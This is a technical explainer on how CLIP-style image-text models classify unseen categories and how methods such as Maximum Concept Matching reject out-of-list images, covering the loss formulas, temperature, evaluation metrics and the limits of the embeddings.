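# Recognising unseen categories and rejecting unfamiliar images in CLIP-style image-text models

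## How does CLIP recognise categories it was never taught, and what counts as an unfamiliar image?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI released in 2021 and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned images. To sort photographs, a user lists some category names, without first collecting labelled examples, and CLIP picks the name that best fits each photograph. CLIP and the many later models that share its design are called contrastive image-text models.

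CLIP compares an image only with the names on the list, so it labels a photograph of a tree "bird" or "car" if those are the only names listed. A useful system would recognise a wide range of categories and also reject images that belong to none of them. Researchers disagree about whether improving one of these abilities weakens the other, and about how larger training sets affect the gap between them.

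### Training on images and captions

An ordinary image classifier has a fixed set of outputs, one for each category it was trained on, and can't name anything else. A network trained on ImageNet, the standard dataset in the field, has 1,000. CLIP compares images with text instead of using fixed outputs. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding), and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the two vectors of a matching pair towards the same direction and pushes mismatched ones apart. A user can then compare any image with any phrase in this shared embedding space.

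CLIP is trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For each batch, the software computes the similarity between every image and every caption, which gives an N-by-N table for N pairs. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and all the other entries, over a billion here, count as mismatches.

The formula that turns this table into a training signal comes from work on X-rays. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, matched radiographs with sentences from radiologists' reports, and CLIP uses a simplified version of their method. For the i-th image in a batch the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

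$$\ell_i^{\,\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i, u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i, u_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of the i-th image, $u_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and $u_k$ is the embedding of the k-th caption in the batch. The sum in the denominator runs over all N captions, including the correct one. The angle brackets denote cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by a small temperature $\tau$ magnifies the differences between similarities, and CLIP learns $\tau$ during training.

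The fraction is a softmax, a formula that converts any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues describe the whole expression as the loss of an N-way classifier that picks which of the N captions belongs to the image. If all the captions score equally, the fraction is 1/N and the loss is log N, or about 10.4 for a batch of 32,768. As the right caption's score rises further above the others, the loss falls towards zero.

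A second loss asks the same question in the other direction, with the caption fixed and the N images competing:

$$\ell_i^{\,\text{text}\to\text{image}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle u_i, v_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_i, v_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

CLIP's total loss is the average of the two over the batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_i^{\,\text{image}\to\text{text}} + \ell_i^{\,\text{text}\to\text{image}}\right)$$

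The image-to-text and text-to-image losses carry equal weight, which is why the contrastive loss is called "symmetric". The text-to-image loss can penalise some failures that the image-to-text loss cannot. For example, a vague caption such as "nice picture" might be fairly close to every image in the batch, and the text-to-image loss penalises it for not being clearly closer to its own image than to the others.

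All this assumes that a caption fits only its own image. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call that assumption "noisy and imperfect". If a batch contains two photographs of golden retrievers, for example, each counts as a mismatch for the other's caption, even if the caption fits both. Their model, SigLIP, removes the competition among captions and treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. But according to *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on adapting such models to new domains, people who classify images with SigLIP typically still apply a softmax over the candidate classes, which makes the classes compete at test time.

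### Why captions produce broad categories

These formulas contain no categories. The loss falls when the embeddings carry any information that helps to tell one caption from another. Suppose a batch contains images captioned "a corgi asleep on a red sofa" and "a tabby asleep on a red sofa". The sofa doesn't help match these images to their captions, so the image embeddings have to record the animal. If the captions instead differed only in the colour of the sofa, the embeddings would have to record that colour. Over many batches, training favours embeddings that record breeds, vehicles, materials, places, artistic styles and much else that people mention in captions.

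*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes each training step as classification on an invented dataset of 32,768 classes, each with one example and defined by a piece of text. A task with ten or a thousand classes is then another list of descriptions. This also suggests that CLIP should be worse at recognising details that captions leave out or that seldom distinguish one caption from another, because learning them does little to lower the loss.

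This account is informal. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* that a theoretical understanding of CLIP "remains elusive", and gave a formal analysis of how the two encoders' features become aligned and why they transfer to new tasks.

### From a list of names to a label

According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, a user can apply CLIP to a classification benchmark by supplying only the names of the categories. Each name usually goes into a template such as "a photo of a dog", because captions are more often phrases than single words. The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes these vectors as fixed classification weights. An ordinary classifier also holds one vector per class in its last layer, but it learns those vectors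 from labelled images, while CLIP computes them from the names. This procedure, called zero-shot classification, predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector.

An example in OpenAI's code repository for CLIP classifies a diagram of CLIP using the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The image encoder produces one vector and the text encoder produces three, one for each label. The program computes the similarity between the image vector and each text vector, scales the results by the temperature and passes them through a softmax. The output, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in its copy of the instructions, is about 99.3% for "a diagram", 0.4% for "a dog" and 0.3% for "a cat", so the chosen label is "a diagram". The choice would be the same without the softmax, which converts the scores to percentages without changing their order.

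"Zero-shot" here means that the model received no labelled examples for this particular task, but CLIP's training set of 400 million captioned images very likely contained many diagrams.

Removing "a diagram" from the list doesn't change the embeddings of "a dog" and "a cat", so the ratio between their scores stays the same and the softmax divides the full 100% between them. Recalculated from OpenAI's figures, the probability of "a dog" rises to about 58%, although neither the diagram nor the model has changed.

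### Three kinds of unfamiliar image

If the list contains only "a dog" and "a cat", the diagram is an out-of-list image because its true category is missing. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) uses "out-of-distribution" in this sense, explicitly defining it relative to the classes of the task and not the pretraining data. The paper introduces Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which rejects an image when its largest softmax probability over the list is too low. One of the paper's harder tests has dogs on the list and wolves among the images to reject. The wolves count as out-of-distribution even though CLIP may have seen many of them in pretraining.

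An image can also be unfamiliar because the pretraining data contained nothing like it. The clearest example in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* is MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. OpenAI's researchers searched their training images and found almost none that resembled it. All ten digits were on the label list, so the correct response was to accept every image and name its digit. CLIP named the digit correctly in 88% of the images, a poor result because very simple methods do better.

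An image can also show a listed category with a changed appearance, which the technical literature calls covariate shift. The same paper shows bananas from several datasets, some in ordinary photographs and others in drawings or odd settings. "Banana" is on the list, so the model should answer "banana" every time. Rejecting the drawings would be a mistake, even though they differ from the usual photographs at least as visibly as a wolf differs from a dog.

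An image can be unfamiliar in more than one way. If a model's label list contains only dog breeds, a pencil sketch of a wolf is both unusual in appearance and out of list, even though wolves may be common in the pretraining data. Adding wolf images to that data can make the model more familiar with wolves, but the sketch remains out of list unless someone adds "wolf" to the labels.

Most published tests of rejection with CLIP-style models use the out-of-list sense, but the terminology is less consistent. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) describes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection at one point as finding images whose labels are absent from the training distribution, and later as filtering out inputs that are irrelevant to the task. Its detection tests measure the second, using ImageNet for the images to accept and datasets of species,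 scenes and textures for the images to reject. In its calibration tests, however, "OOD datasets" means sketches, renditions and other unusual versions of ImageNet categories, which the model should accept. Readers who see "OOD" therefore have to check which images the model is meant to reject.

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that CLIP-style models still rely on a form of the "closed-set assumption", even though CLIP's enormous training set seemed to have solved that problem. The original assumption, criticised since 2013, was that every class a model is used on appeared in its training set. The paper argues that the assumption now applies to the finite list of labels the user supplies, which it calls the query set. Whether an object is unknown therefore depends on which labels the user typed.

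To apply that definition, they classify each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once without the image's true class. Every answer in the second round is necessarily wrong, and they call it an open-set error. Because both rounds use the same photographs, a model can't succeed by detecting that the images to reject come from a different collection, as it could if the test compared ImageNet with landscape photographs. However, some of the rejections become very hard, and the test is stricter than what many practical systems face. For example, ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so removing one leaves similar breeds on the list.

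### Measuring rejection and confidence

To reject images, a system needs a score for each one and a threshold above which it accepts them. For example, four acceptable images might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four out-of-list images might score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable image scores higher than a randomly chosen image that the system should reject. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. The acceptable image scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs here, so the AUROC is 81%, compared with 50% for chance.

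FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of out-of-list images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of acceptable images pass. Lower is better. With only four acceptable images, all four have to pass, so the threshold is 0.4. Two of the four out-of-list images also pass, so the FPR95 is 50%.

Precision at 95% recall uses the same threshold and is the share of accepted images that belong to a listed category. Here it is four out of six, or 67%. If the number of out-of-list images doubles while their scores stay the same, AUROC and FPR95 do not change, but precision drops to four out of eight.

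Miller and colleagues prefer measures based on precision for this reason. In their results for object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them, AUROC and precision ranked two detectors, ViLD and VLDet, in opposite orders. ViLD made nearly 1.5 million open-set errors on 4,952 images and VLDet made about 113,000, yet ViLD had the higher AUROC, at 97.0% compared with 92.8%. Precision at 95% recall was 7.5% for ViLD and 21.9% for VLDet.

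Precision also needs care because the good inputs in this protocol are the images that a model labelled correctly with the full list, so a more accurate model starts with more of them. CLIP labelled 31,023 of the 50,000 images correctly, and LanguageBind, a later model, labelled 39,243 correctly. If both models accepted every input, CLIP's precision would be 38% and LanguageBind's would be 44%. Part of any advantage LanguageBind shows in precision therefore comes from its higher accuracy rather than from telling good inputs from bad.

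Calibration is a separate matter. A model is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which one sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in the m-th bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of them that are correct and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 20 percentage points. Researchers normally compute ECE on images whose category is on the list, since an out-of-list image has no right answer to be confident about.

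Overconfidence and failing to separate images the model should accept from those it should reject are different faults, and a model can have one without the other. Suppose a model gives every acceptable image 99% and every out-of-list image 95%. It is far too confident about the second group, but a threshold of 97% sorts the images perfectly. Another model might give every image 60% and be right on 60% of the listed images. Its ECE on those images is zero, but no threshold can separate them from out-of-list images.

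The number of open-set errors is therefore not very informative by itself. Miller and colleagues say that a high number is tolerable if the errors have low scores, but in their tests the scores often weren't low. The classifiers gave some out-of-list images very high softmax scores, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excluded most of the correct answers. The object detectors had more trouble with correct detections that scored too low to distinguish from the errors.

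## Why is the model confident when no label fits?

CLIP gives high scores even when no label fits the image, mainly because the softmax compares the labels only with each other. It also applies the softmax at a very low temperature, which turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Training doesn't correct this, because every training image comes with its own caption.

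### The missing "none of these"

As *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) sets out, the probability CLIP assigns to the k-th of K labels is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

where $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the label, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The K probabilities add up to 1, so there is nothing left over for "none of these". If every similarity falls by the same amount $c$, the probabilities don't change, because the same factor appears above and below the line and cancels:

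$$\frac{\exp((s_k-c)/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp((s_i-c)/\tau)} = \frac{e^{-c/\tau}\exp(s_k/\tau)}{e^{-c/\tau}\sum_i \exp(s_i/\tau)} = p_k$$

Suppose the labels are "dog", "cat", "horse", "car" and "boat". A photograph of a dog might have the similarities in the first row below, and a photograph of a teapot might have similarities 0.06 lower for every label. These numbers are invented, but Ming and colleagues report that CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

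| Photograph | dog | cat | horse | car | boat | Top probability, temperature 0.01 | Top probability, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 97% | 21% |
| Teapot | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 97% | 21% |

A temperature of 0.01 multiplies the similarities by 100. "Dog" then leads the other labels by 4, 5, 6 and 6 in both rows, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{-4}+e^{-5}+2e^{-6})$, or about 0.97. At a temperature of 1, the leads are only 0.04 to 0.06, and the probability is barely above the 0.2 an even split would give.

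The higher temperature makes the model less confident about both photographs, but it doesn't help tell them apart. A threshold on the raw similarity would, and so would a sixth option, "none of these", with a fixed similarity of 0.27. At CLIP's temperature, the dog photograph would still get "dog" with 93% probability, while the teapot would get "none of these" with 95%. But CLIP doesn't supply the 0.27. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes its zero-shot classifier as having one output for each name and "no bias", meaning that it adds no constants to the scores.

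### Why the temperature is so low

OpenAI started CLIP's temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it. At that starting value, the dog photograph above would get only 34%. OpenAI also capped the multiplier at 100, because training otherwise became unstable. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) found a temperature of exactly 0.01, which equals a multiplier of 100, in every CLIP model it considered, so those models had reached the cap.

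The size of the training batches helps to explain why the model learns a low temperature. Suppose an image's similarity to its own caption is 0.1 higher than its similarity to each of the other 32,767 captions in the batch, which is a large margin when most similarities lie between 0.1 and 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the correct caption would get a probability of only about 0.003%, because the terms for the other captions add up to far more than its own. At a temperature of 0.01, it would get about 40%. A low temperature therefore greatly reduces the loss.

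A user then applies the same temperature to a much shorter list. With the same margin of 0.1, the best label gets a probability of about 96% on a list of 1,000 names and 99.98% on a list of five. Such probabilities may also be too high for images whose correct label is on the list. This is a question of calibration, which a later section compares across pretraining corpora.

### What training leaves out

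Every image in CLIP's training batches has a matching caption, so the model is never trained to answer that none fits. The contrastive loss also depends only on differences between similarities. If all the matching pairs in a batch score 0.30 and all the mismatched pairs score 0.10, the loss is the same as it would be with 0.25 and 0.05. So the loss doesn't set a minimum similarity for a match.

There is some theory about what ideal training would produce. It uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often an image $x$ and a caption $y$ occur together than they would by chance:

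$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between an image and a caption is zero if they are unrelated and positive if they tend to go together. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark paper, considers the image-to-text loss, which trains the model to pick the right caption for each image. The ideal score under this loss is the PMI plus a term $b(x)$ that depends only on the image. That term shifts the scores of all captions for an image equally, so it doesn't affect which caption scores highest. It could make a threshold unreliable, though, because a threshold applies the same cutoff to scores from different images.

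CLIP also uses the text-to-image loss, in which images compete for a caption, and this improves matters. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, analysed the two losses together and gave the ideal score as

$$g^*(x,y) = \text{PMI}(x,y) + \Gamma$$

where $\Gamma$ is a single constant for all pairs. An arbitrary offset for each image would now raise the loss, because it would disturb the competition between images. In this ideal case, the teapot's low similarity to "dog" would be real evidence against the label, and scores from different images would be comparable. Training would still leave $\Gamma$ open, so someone would have to use example images to decide where the threshold should be.

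Real models don't reach this ideal. Uesaka and colleagues point out that the optimisation may not find the best solution and that the similarity of two single vectors may not be flexible enough to represent it. Raw similarity is still informative. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that the best label's similarity tends to be higher for listed images than for out-of-list ones, though Ming and colleagues show that the two groups overlap. SigLIP's yes-or-no loss does depend on the absolute level of each score, and a later section covers whether this helps with rejection.

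### How Maximum Concept Matching scores an image

MCM keeps CLIP as it is and changes the temperature. It works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity $s_i$ between the image and each of the K names, as in ordinary zero-shot classification.
2. Apply a softmax, normally at a temperature of 1, and take the largest probability as the score.
3. Accept the image if the score is at least $\lambda$, and give it the label with the highest similarity.

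In symbols, the score is

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ is usually the value that accepts 95% of listed images. MCM needs no examples of out-of-list images and no further training.

MCM can't separate the dog from the teapot in the example above, because a softmax ignores a uniform shift at any temperature. A higher temperature helps only when it changes which of two images scores higher. At 0.01 the score depends almost entirely on how far the best label is ahead of its closest rivals. At 1, the differences between similarities are small compared with the temperature, and the score is approximately

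$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max}-\bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity and $\bar{s}$ is the average over the whole list. MCM therefore measures how far the best label stands above the average label.

This matters when two labels on the list resemble each other. Suppose a list of five labels includes "dog" and "puppy", and a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.30 for "dog", 0.29 for "puppy" and 0.20 for the other three. An out-of-list image has 0.24 for one label and 0.21 for the other four. At CLIP's own temperature, the top label gets a probability of 73% for the dog photograph, because "puppy" takes 27%, and 83% for the out-of-list image. At a temperature of 1, the dog photograph correctly scores higher, with 21.3% against 20.5%.

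The approximation also explains why the exact temperature matters little once it is high enough. Raising it further moves all the scores closer to 1/K but hardly changes their order. Ming and colleagues found similar performance for temperatures from 0.5 to 100. Lee and colleagues also settled on 1 after testing several models, although their score includes extra phrases meant to match out-of-list images. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies MCM to medical models, instead treats the temperature as dependent on the dataset.

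### When MCM is at least as good as raw similarity

Ming and colleagues also proved a theorem comparing MCM with a simpler rule, which accepts an image if its highest raw cosine similarity exceeds a threshold $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$ ("wo" stands for "without softmax").

The theorem relies on an observation about out-of-list images, which is that they tend to be about equally similar to every label. Ming and colleagues attribute this to contrastive training, which spreads embeddings out over a sphere in a space of 512 or more dimensions, where points tend to be about equally far apart. Their formal assumption leaves out the best label. If $s_{(1)}$ is the highest similarity and $s_{(2)}$ the second highest, then every out-of-list image must satisfy

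$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq \text{best}}\bigl(s_{(2)} - s_i\bigr) < \delta$$

for some positive number $\delta$. In other words, the labels other than the best one are on average less than $\delta$ below the runner-up.

Under this assumption, MCM accepts no more out-of-list images than the raw-similarity rule does at any temperature above

$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)\bigl(\lambda^{\text{wo}} + \delta - s_{(2)}\bigr)}{K\lambda - 1}$$

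The proof begins with an out-of-list image that MCM accepts. Its score is above $\lambda$, which is the same as saying

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp\left(\frac{s_i - s_{(1)}}{\tau}\right) < \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Since $e^x$ is never less than $1+x$, one can replace each exponential with $1+x$ and the inequality still holds. Rearranging gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(s_{(1)} - s_i\bigr) > \left(K - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\tau$$

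The left side is the best label's total lead over the others. It equals K − 1 times its lead over the runner-up, plus the runner-up's total lead over the rest, which the assumption limits to less than $(K-1)\delta$. It follows that

$$s_{(1)} > s_{(2)} - \delta + \frac{K - 1/\lambda}{K-1}\,\tau$$

If $\tau$ is greater than $T$, the right side is greater than $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$, so the raw-similarity rule would have accepted this image too. That rule therefore makes every false acceptance that MCM makes, so MCM's false positive rate can't be higher.

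To see whether the condition holds in practice, Ming and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet categories, with plant photographs from iNaturalist as the images to reject. From the distributions of scores they estimated $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$ at 0.26, $\delta$ at 0.03, the runner-up's similarity at 0.23 and $\lambda$ at 0.011. This gives

$$T \approx \frac{0.011 \times 99 \times (0.26 + 0.03 - 0.23)}{100 \times 0.011 - 1} \approx 0.65$$

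Their temperature of 1 is above this threshold, so the guarantee appears to apply. In the experiment, MCM's FPR95 was 22.6 percentage points lower than raw similarity's.

The calculation is sensitive to its inputs, however. With 100 labels the score can't fall below 0.01, so the denominator is the small difference between $100\lambda$ and 1, and rounding $\lambda$ has a large effect. If $\lambda$ were 0.0105 instead of 0.0115, T would be about 1.25 instead of 0.46, and the check would fail. The check also uses one typical value for the runner-up's similarity, which varies from image to image. With the other estimates unchanged, an image whose runner-up scored 0.19 would need a temperature of about 1.09. The experiment is therefore better evidence for MCM than the numerical check.

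The guarantee doesn't cover CLIP's own temperature of 0.01. With these estimates, T gets smaller as the threshold $\lambda$ increases, but $\lambda$ is a probability and can't exceed 1, where T is still 0.06. The guarantee fails to reach lower temperatures because the proof replaces $e^x$ with $1+x$. For a label 0.1 below the best one, at a temperature of 1, $e^x$ is 0.905 and $1+x$ is 0.900. At a temperature of 0.01, they are 0.00005 and −9, so the inequality still holds but is too loose to be useful. The theorem therefore leaves open whether low temperatures are worse than raw similarity.

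### Results with and without the softmax

Ming and colleagues tested both rules with CLIP-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models, on several lists of categories. The images to reject came from four collections of plants, scenes and textures. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Listed categories | Raw similarity | MCM, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 69.08% | 42.74% |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93% | 2.60% |
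| ImageNet-10 | 2.22% | 0.33% |
| Food-101 | 2.37% | 1.86% |
| Stanford-Cars | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Oxford-Pet | 0.14% | 1.70% |

MCM is much better on the full ImageNet list, although it still accepts more than two in five of the images it should reject. Ming and colleagues attribute the gain to the softmax, which they say magnifies differences between similarities that are close together. That seems doubtful at a temperature of 1, where the softmax is almost linear, and even more doubtful at 100, where they found similar performance. MCM more likely gains by subtracting the image's average similarity. Some images probably have higher similarities to all labels for reasons unrelated to their category, as with the term $b(x)$ above, and the subtraction removes that variation.

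The Oxford-Pet result fits this explanation. All the dataset's labels are cat and dog breeds, so a photograph of any pet fits every label fairly well, while a photograph of a plant fits none. The average similarity is therefore a good indicator of whether an image belongs, but MCM discards it. Raw similarity accepted 0.14% of the out-of-list images and MCM accepted 1.70%. Both rates are low, but MCM's is higher, so at least one condition of the theorem can't have held for that list.

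The overall level is also useful in classifiers trained on labelled images. Ming and colleagues trained such a classifier on CLIP-B/16's image features, using ImageNet's labels. Rejecting images by its largest softmax probability gave an FPR95 of 59.89%. They also tried the energy score, $\log\sum_i \exp(z_i)$, where $z_i$ is the classifier's score for the i-th category before the softmax. If all the $z_i$ rise by the same amount, the energy score rises by that amount too, whereas the softmax probabilities stay the same. The energy score reduced FPR95 to 35.92%, which is also lower than MCM's 42.74%, although MCM needs no labelled images.

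### A wolf when "dog" is on the list

An out-of-list image is more similar to one label than to the others when that label is closely related to what the image shows. With the list "dog", "cat", "horse", "car" and "boat", a photograph of a wolf might have similarities of 0.28, 0.22, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.18. CLIP would call it a dog with more than 99% confidence. Its MCM score would be 21.4%, compared with 20.9% for the dog photograph in the first example, so any threshold that accepted that dog would also accept the wolf.

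This wolf satisfies the theorem's formal assumption, which ignores the best label. The other four labels are on average 0.02 below the runner-up, within the 0.03 that Ming and colleagues estimated. But the theorem guarantees only that MCM accepts no more out-of-list images than raw similarity does, so if raw similarity accepts every wolf, MCM can too.

The formal assumption fails when several labels resemble the image. Suppose a list of 100 names includes "husky" and "malamute", and an image of a wolf scores 0.28 and 0.27 for these and 0.19 for every other label. On average, the labels other than the best score about 0.08 below the runner-up. If the other ImageNet-100 estimates stay the same, raising $\delta$ to 0.08 to allow for such images increases T to about 1.2, so a temperature of 1 no longer qualifies. The test by Miller and colleagues is likely to produce such cases because it removes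 each image's true class from the list.

MCM did well in Ming and colleagues' dog-and-wolf test, with an FPR95 of 5.00%. The test has ten categories on the list and takes the images to reject from 20 related ones. Because the FPR95 is an average over those 20 categories, MCM could still have failed on one of them. If the categories are equal in size, it would also score 5% by accepting every wolf and rejecting all images from the other 19.

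*COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining CLIP with other classifiers, found that zero-shot CLIP is generally better at rejecting images very different from the listed categories than similar ones. CLIP did especially badly at rejecting similar images when the listed categories were textures. A ResNet-18, a small conventional network, did significantly better on the same task after training on labelled texture images.

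## Does the shared embedding space hide novelty or reveal it?

The model accepted the wolf as a dog because the score compared the image only with the names on the list. The wolf's embedding may still differ from a dog's, so a better score could reject it. But no score can do so if the image encoder has discarded whatever distinguishes the two animals. CLIP-style models have both problems, and people can easily mistake a weak score for a fault in the embedding.

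### Details that the encoder discards

The rejection scores discussed here have the form $S(x) = h(g(x))$, where the encoder $g$ turns the image $x$ into an embedding and $h$ turns the embedding into a score. If two images have the same embedding, they get the same score whatever $h$ is. CLIP-B/16 reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image to 512, so the embedding can't keep all the information in the image.

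The encoder is likely to lose details that captions rarely mention, such as a mushroom's gills. A poisonous species might then get almost the same embedding as its edible relative, and a user whose label list includes "chanterelle" would get that label for both.

In 2024, Tong and colleagues described pairs of images that look clearly different to people but that CLIP embeds almost identically. These pairs show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with ordinary photographs.

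In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced similar cases. They used ViT-G, a very large CLIP model, and two datasets of small photographs. The listed categories were the 100 in CIFAR-100, and the images to reject came from CIFAR-10, which has other categories. They paired each image to reject with a random listed image, then adjusted the pixels of the image to reject over 250 steps to bring the two embeddings together. In one example, they moved the embedding of a deer towards that of an apple.

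Adversarial changes to the images lowered AUROC from 94.2% to 49.5% when the score used category names, and from 87.6% to 50.3% when it used the most similar listed image. Both results are about chance. Adaloglou and colleagues call the changes invisible to humans, but they also found them quite visible along the edges of the model's image patches. With an extra term that smoothed the changes, AUROC was still only 51.9% and 55.8%. An attack like this shows how the encoder can fail in the worst case, but such images are unlikely to occur by accident.

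Discarding detail is also useful. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, and an encoder that kept every visual difference would make it harder to accept as one. Lee and colleagues added noise and blur to both listed and out-of-list images, and CLIP-B/16's AUROC stayed fairly stable for most kinds of damage. It fell more with salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white pixels over the image.

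### Detecting the absence of the familiar

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that successful methods for recognising new categories in images detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Images of new categories tend to produce feature vectors with smaller norms and fewer strongly active features. If the hypothesis is right, these methods should fail when a photograph contains a familiar object beside a new one, because the familiar features are still present.

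The hypothesis concerns ordinary classifiers, but MCM fits it by construction, since its formula contains only similarities to listed names. A new feature can lower the score only indirectly, by taking up room in the embedding. Suppose $v$ is the embedding of the dog photograph from the earlier example, and $b$ is a feature specific to wolves that is perpendicular to $v$ and to all five label vectors. A wolf's embedding might then be

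$$v' = 0.954\,v + 0.3\,b$$

where the two coefficients keep the length at 1. Every similarity to a label is multiplied by 0.954. The best label's lead over the average label falls from 0.042 to 0.040, which hardly changes the MCM score. The embedding contains plenty of evidence that the animal isn't a dog, and the score ignores nearly all of it. If someone adds the word "wolf" to the comparison, and its text vector points partly along $b$, the same feature counts directly.

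MCM also can't use one signal that Dietterich and Guyer found in classifiers, a short image vector, because cosine similarity divides by the vector's length. A score that used the length might do better, but that would need testing on CLIP's features because CLIP is trained differently from those classifiers.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a related problem it calls the "familiarity trap", in which models tend to mistake new categories for very similar known ones, and do so with high confidence. It uses a taxonomy of labels to build tests in which the new categories are increasingly distant from the known ones. A single score across all new categories would average over these distances and could hide the cases where a model fails.

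### Missing features and irrelevant features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that a classifier trained only on listed categories need not learn what distinguishes them from anything else. Feature-based methods measure how far an image's features are from those seen in training, and output-based methods measure how uncertain the classifier is about which label to choose. Neither directly measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

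A small network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks demonstrates the first problem. It recognised these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. A score based on distances between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network had to tell cats from vehicles, and features that do this also fit dogs.

To measure how much information is missing in larger models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both listed and out-of-list images. They call this an oracle because a real system wouldn't have the out-of-list images in advance. They count any remaining error as "irreducible". In one test, ImageNet was the list and the images to reject came from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of similar photographs in other categories. The error was above 5% even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large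 model trained on 142 million images without captions. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find.

The second problem is that a model's useful features may be mixed in with many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues restricted the distance-based score to the 32 to 256 directions that worked best for rejecting a given set of images, and its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at rejecting textures and plants, so a user who doesn't know which unfamiliar images will appear can't choose the right directions beforehand.

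Only part of this argument applies to CLIP. Its encoder didn't learn from the user's list. If captions mention both dogs and wolves, training favours features that separate them, even when a user later lists only "dog". Li and colleagues also say that diverse pretraining, including examples similar to the images to reject, reduces the problem.

Someone still has to decide which of CLIP's features should count as evidence that an image doesn't belong, so the problem of irrelevant features remains. Uncertainty about which label is right can still be confused with uncertainty about whether any label fits. If the list includes "keyboard", "mouse" and "monitor", a photograph of a desk might fit all three equally well. Li and colleagues found that their models were much less certain about ImageNet photographs with several correct labels than about other ImageNet photographs. Using uncertainty to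 distinguish these multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD images gave an AUROC of only about 60%.

Their results for CLIP also suggest a limited improvement. With thresholds that accept 95% of ImageNet images, a CLIP ViT-L/14 accepted 63% to 72% of ImageNet-OOD images, depending on the score, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet accepted 77% to 82%.

### Comparing images with names or with other images

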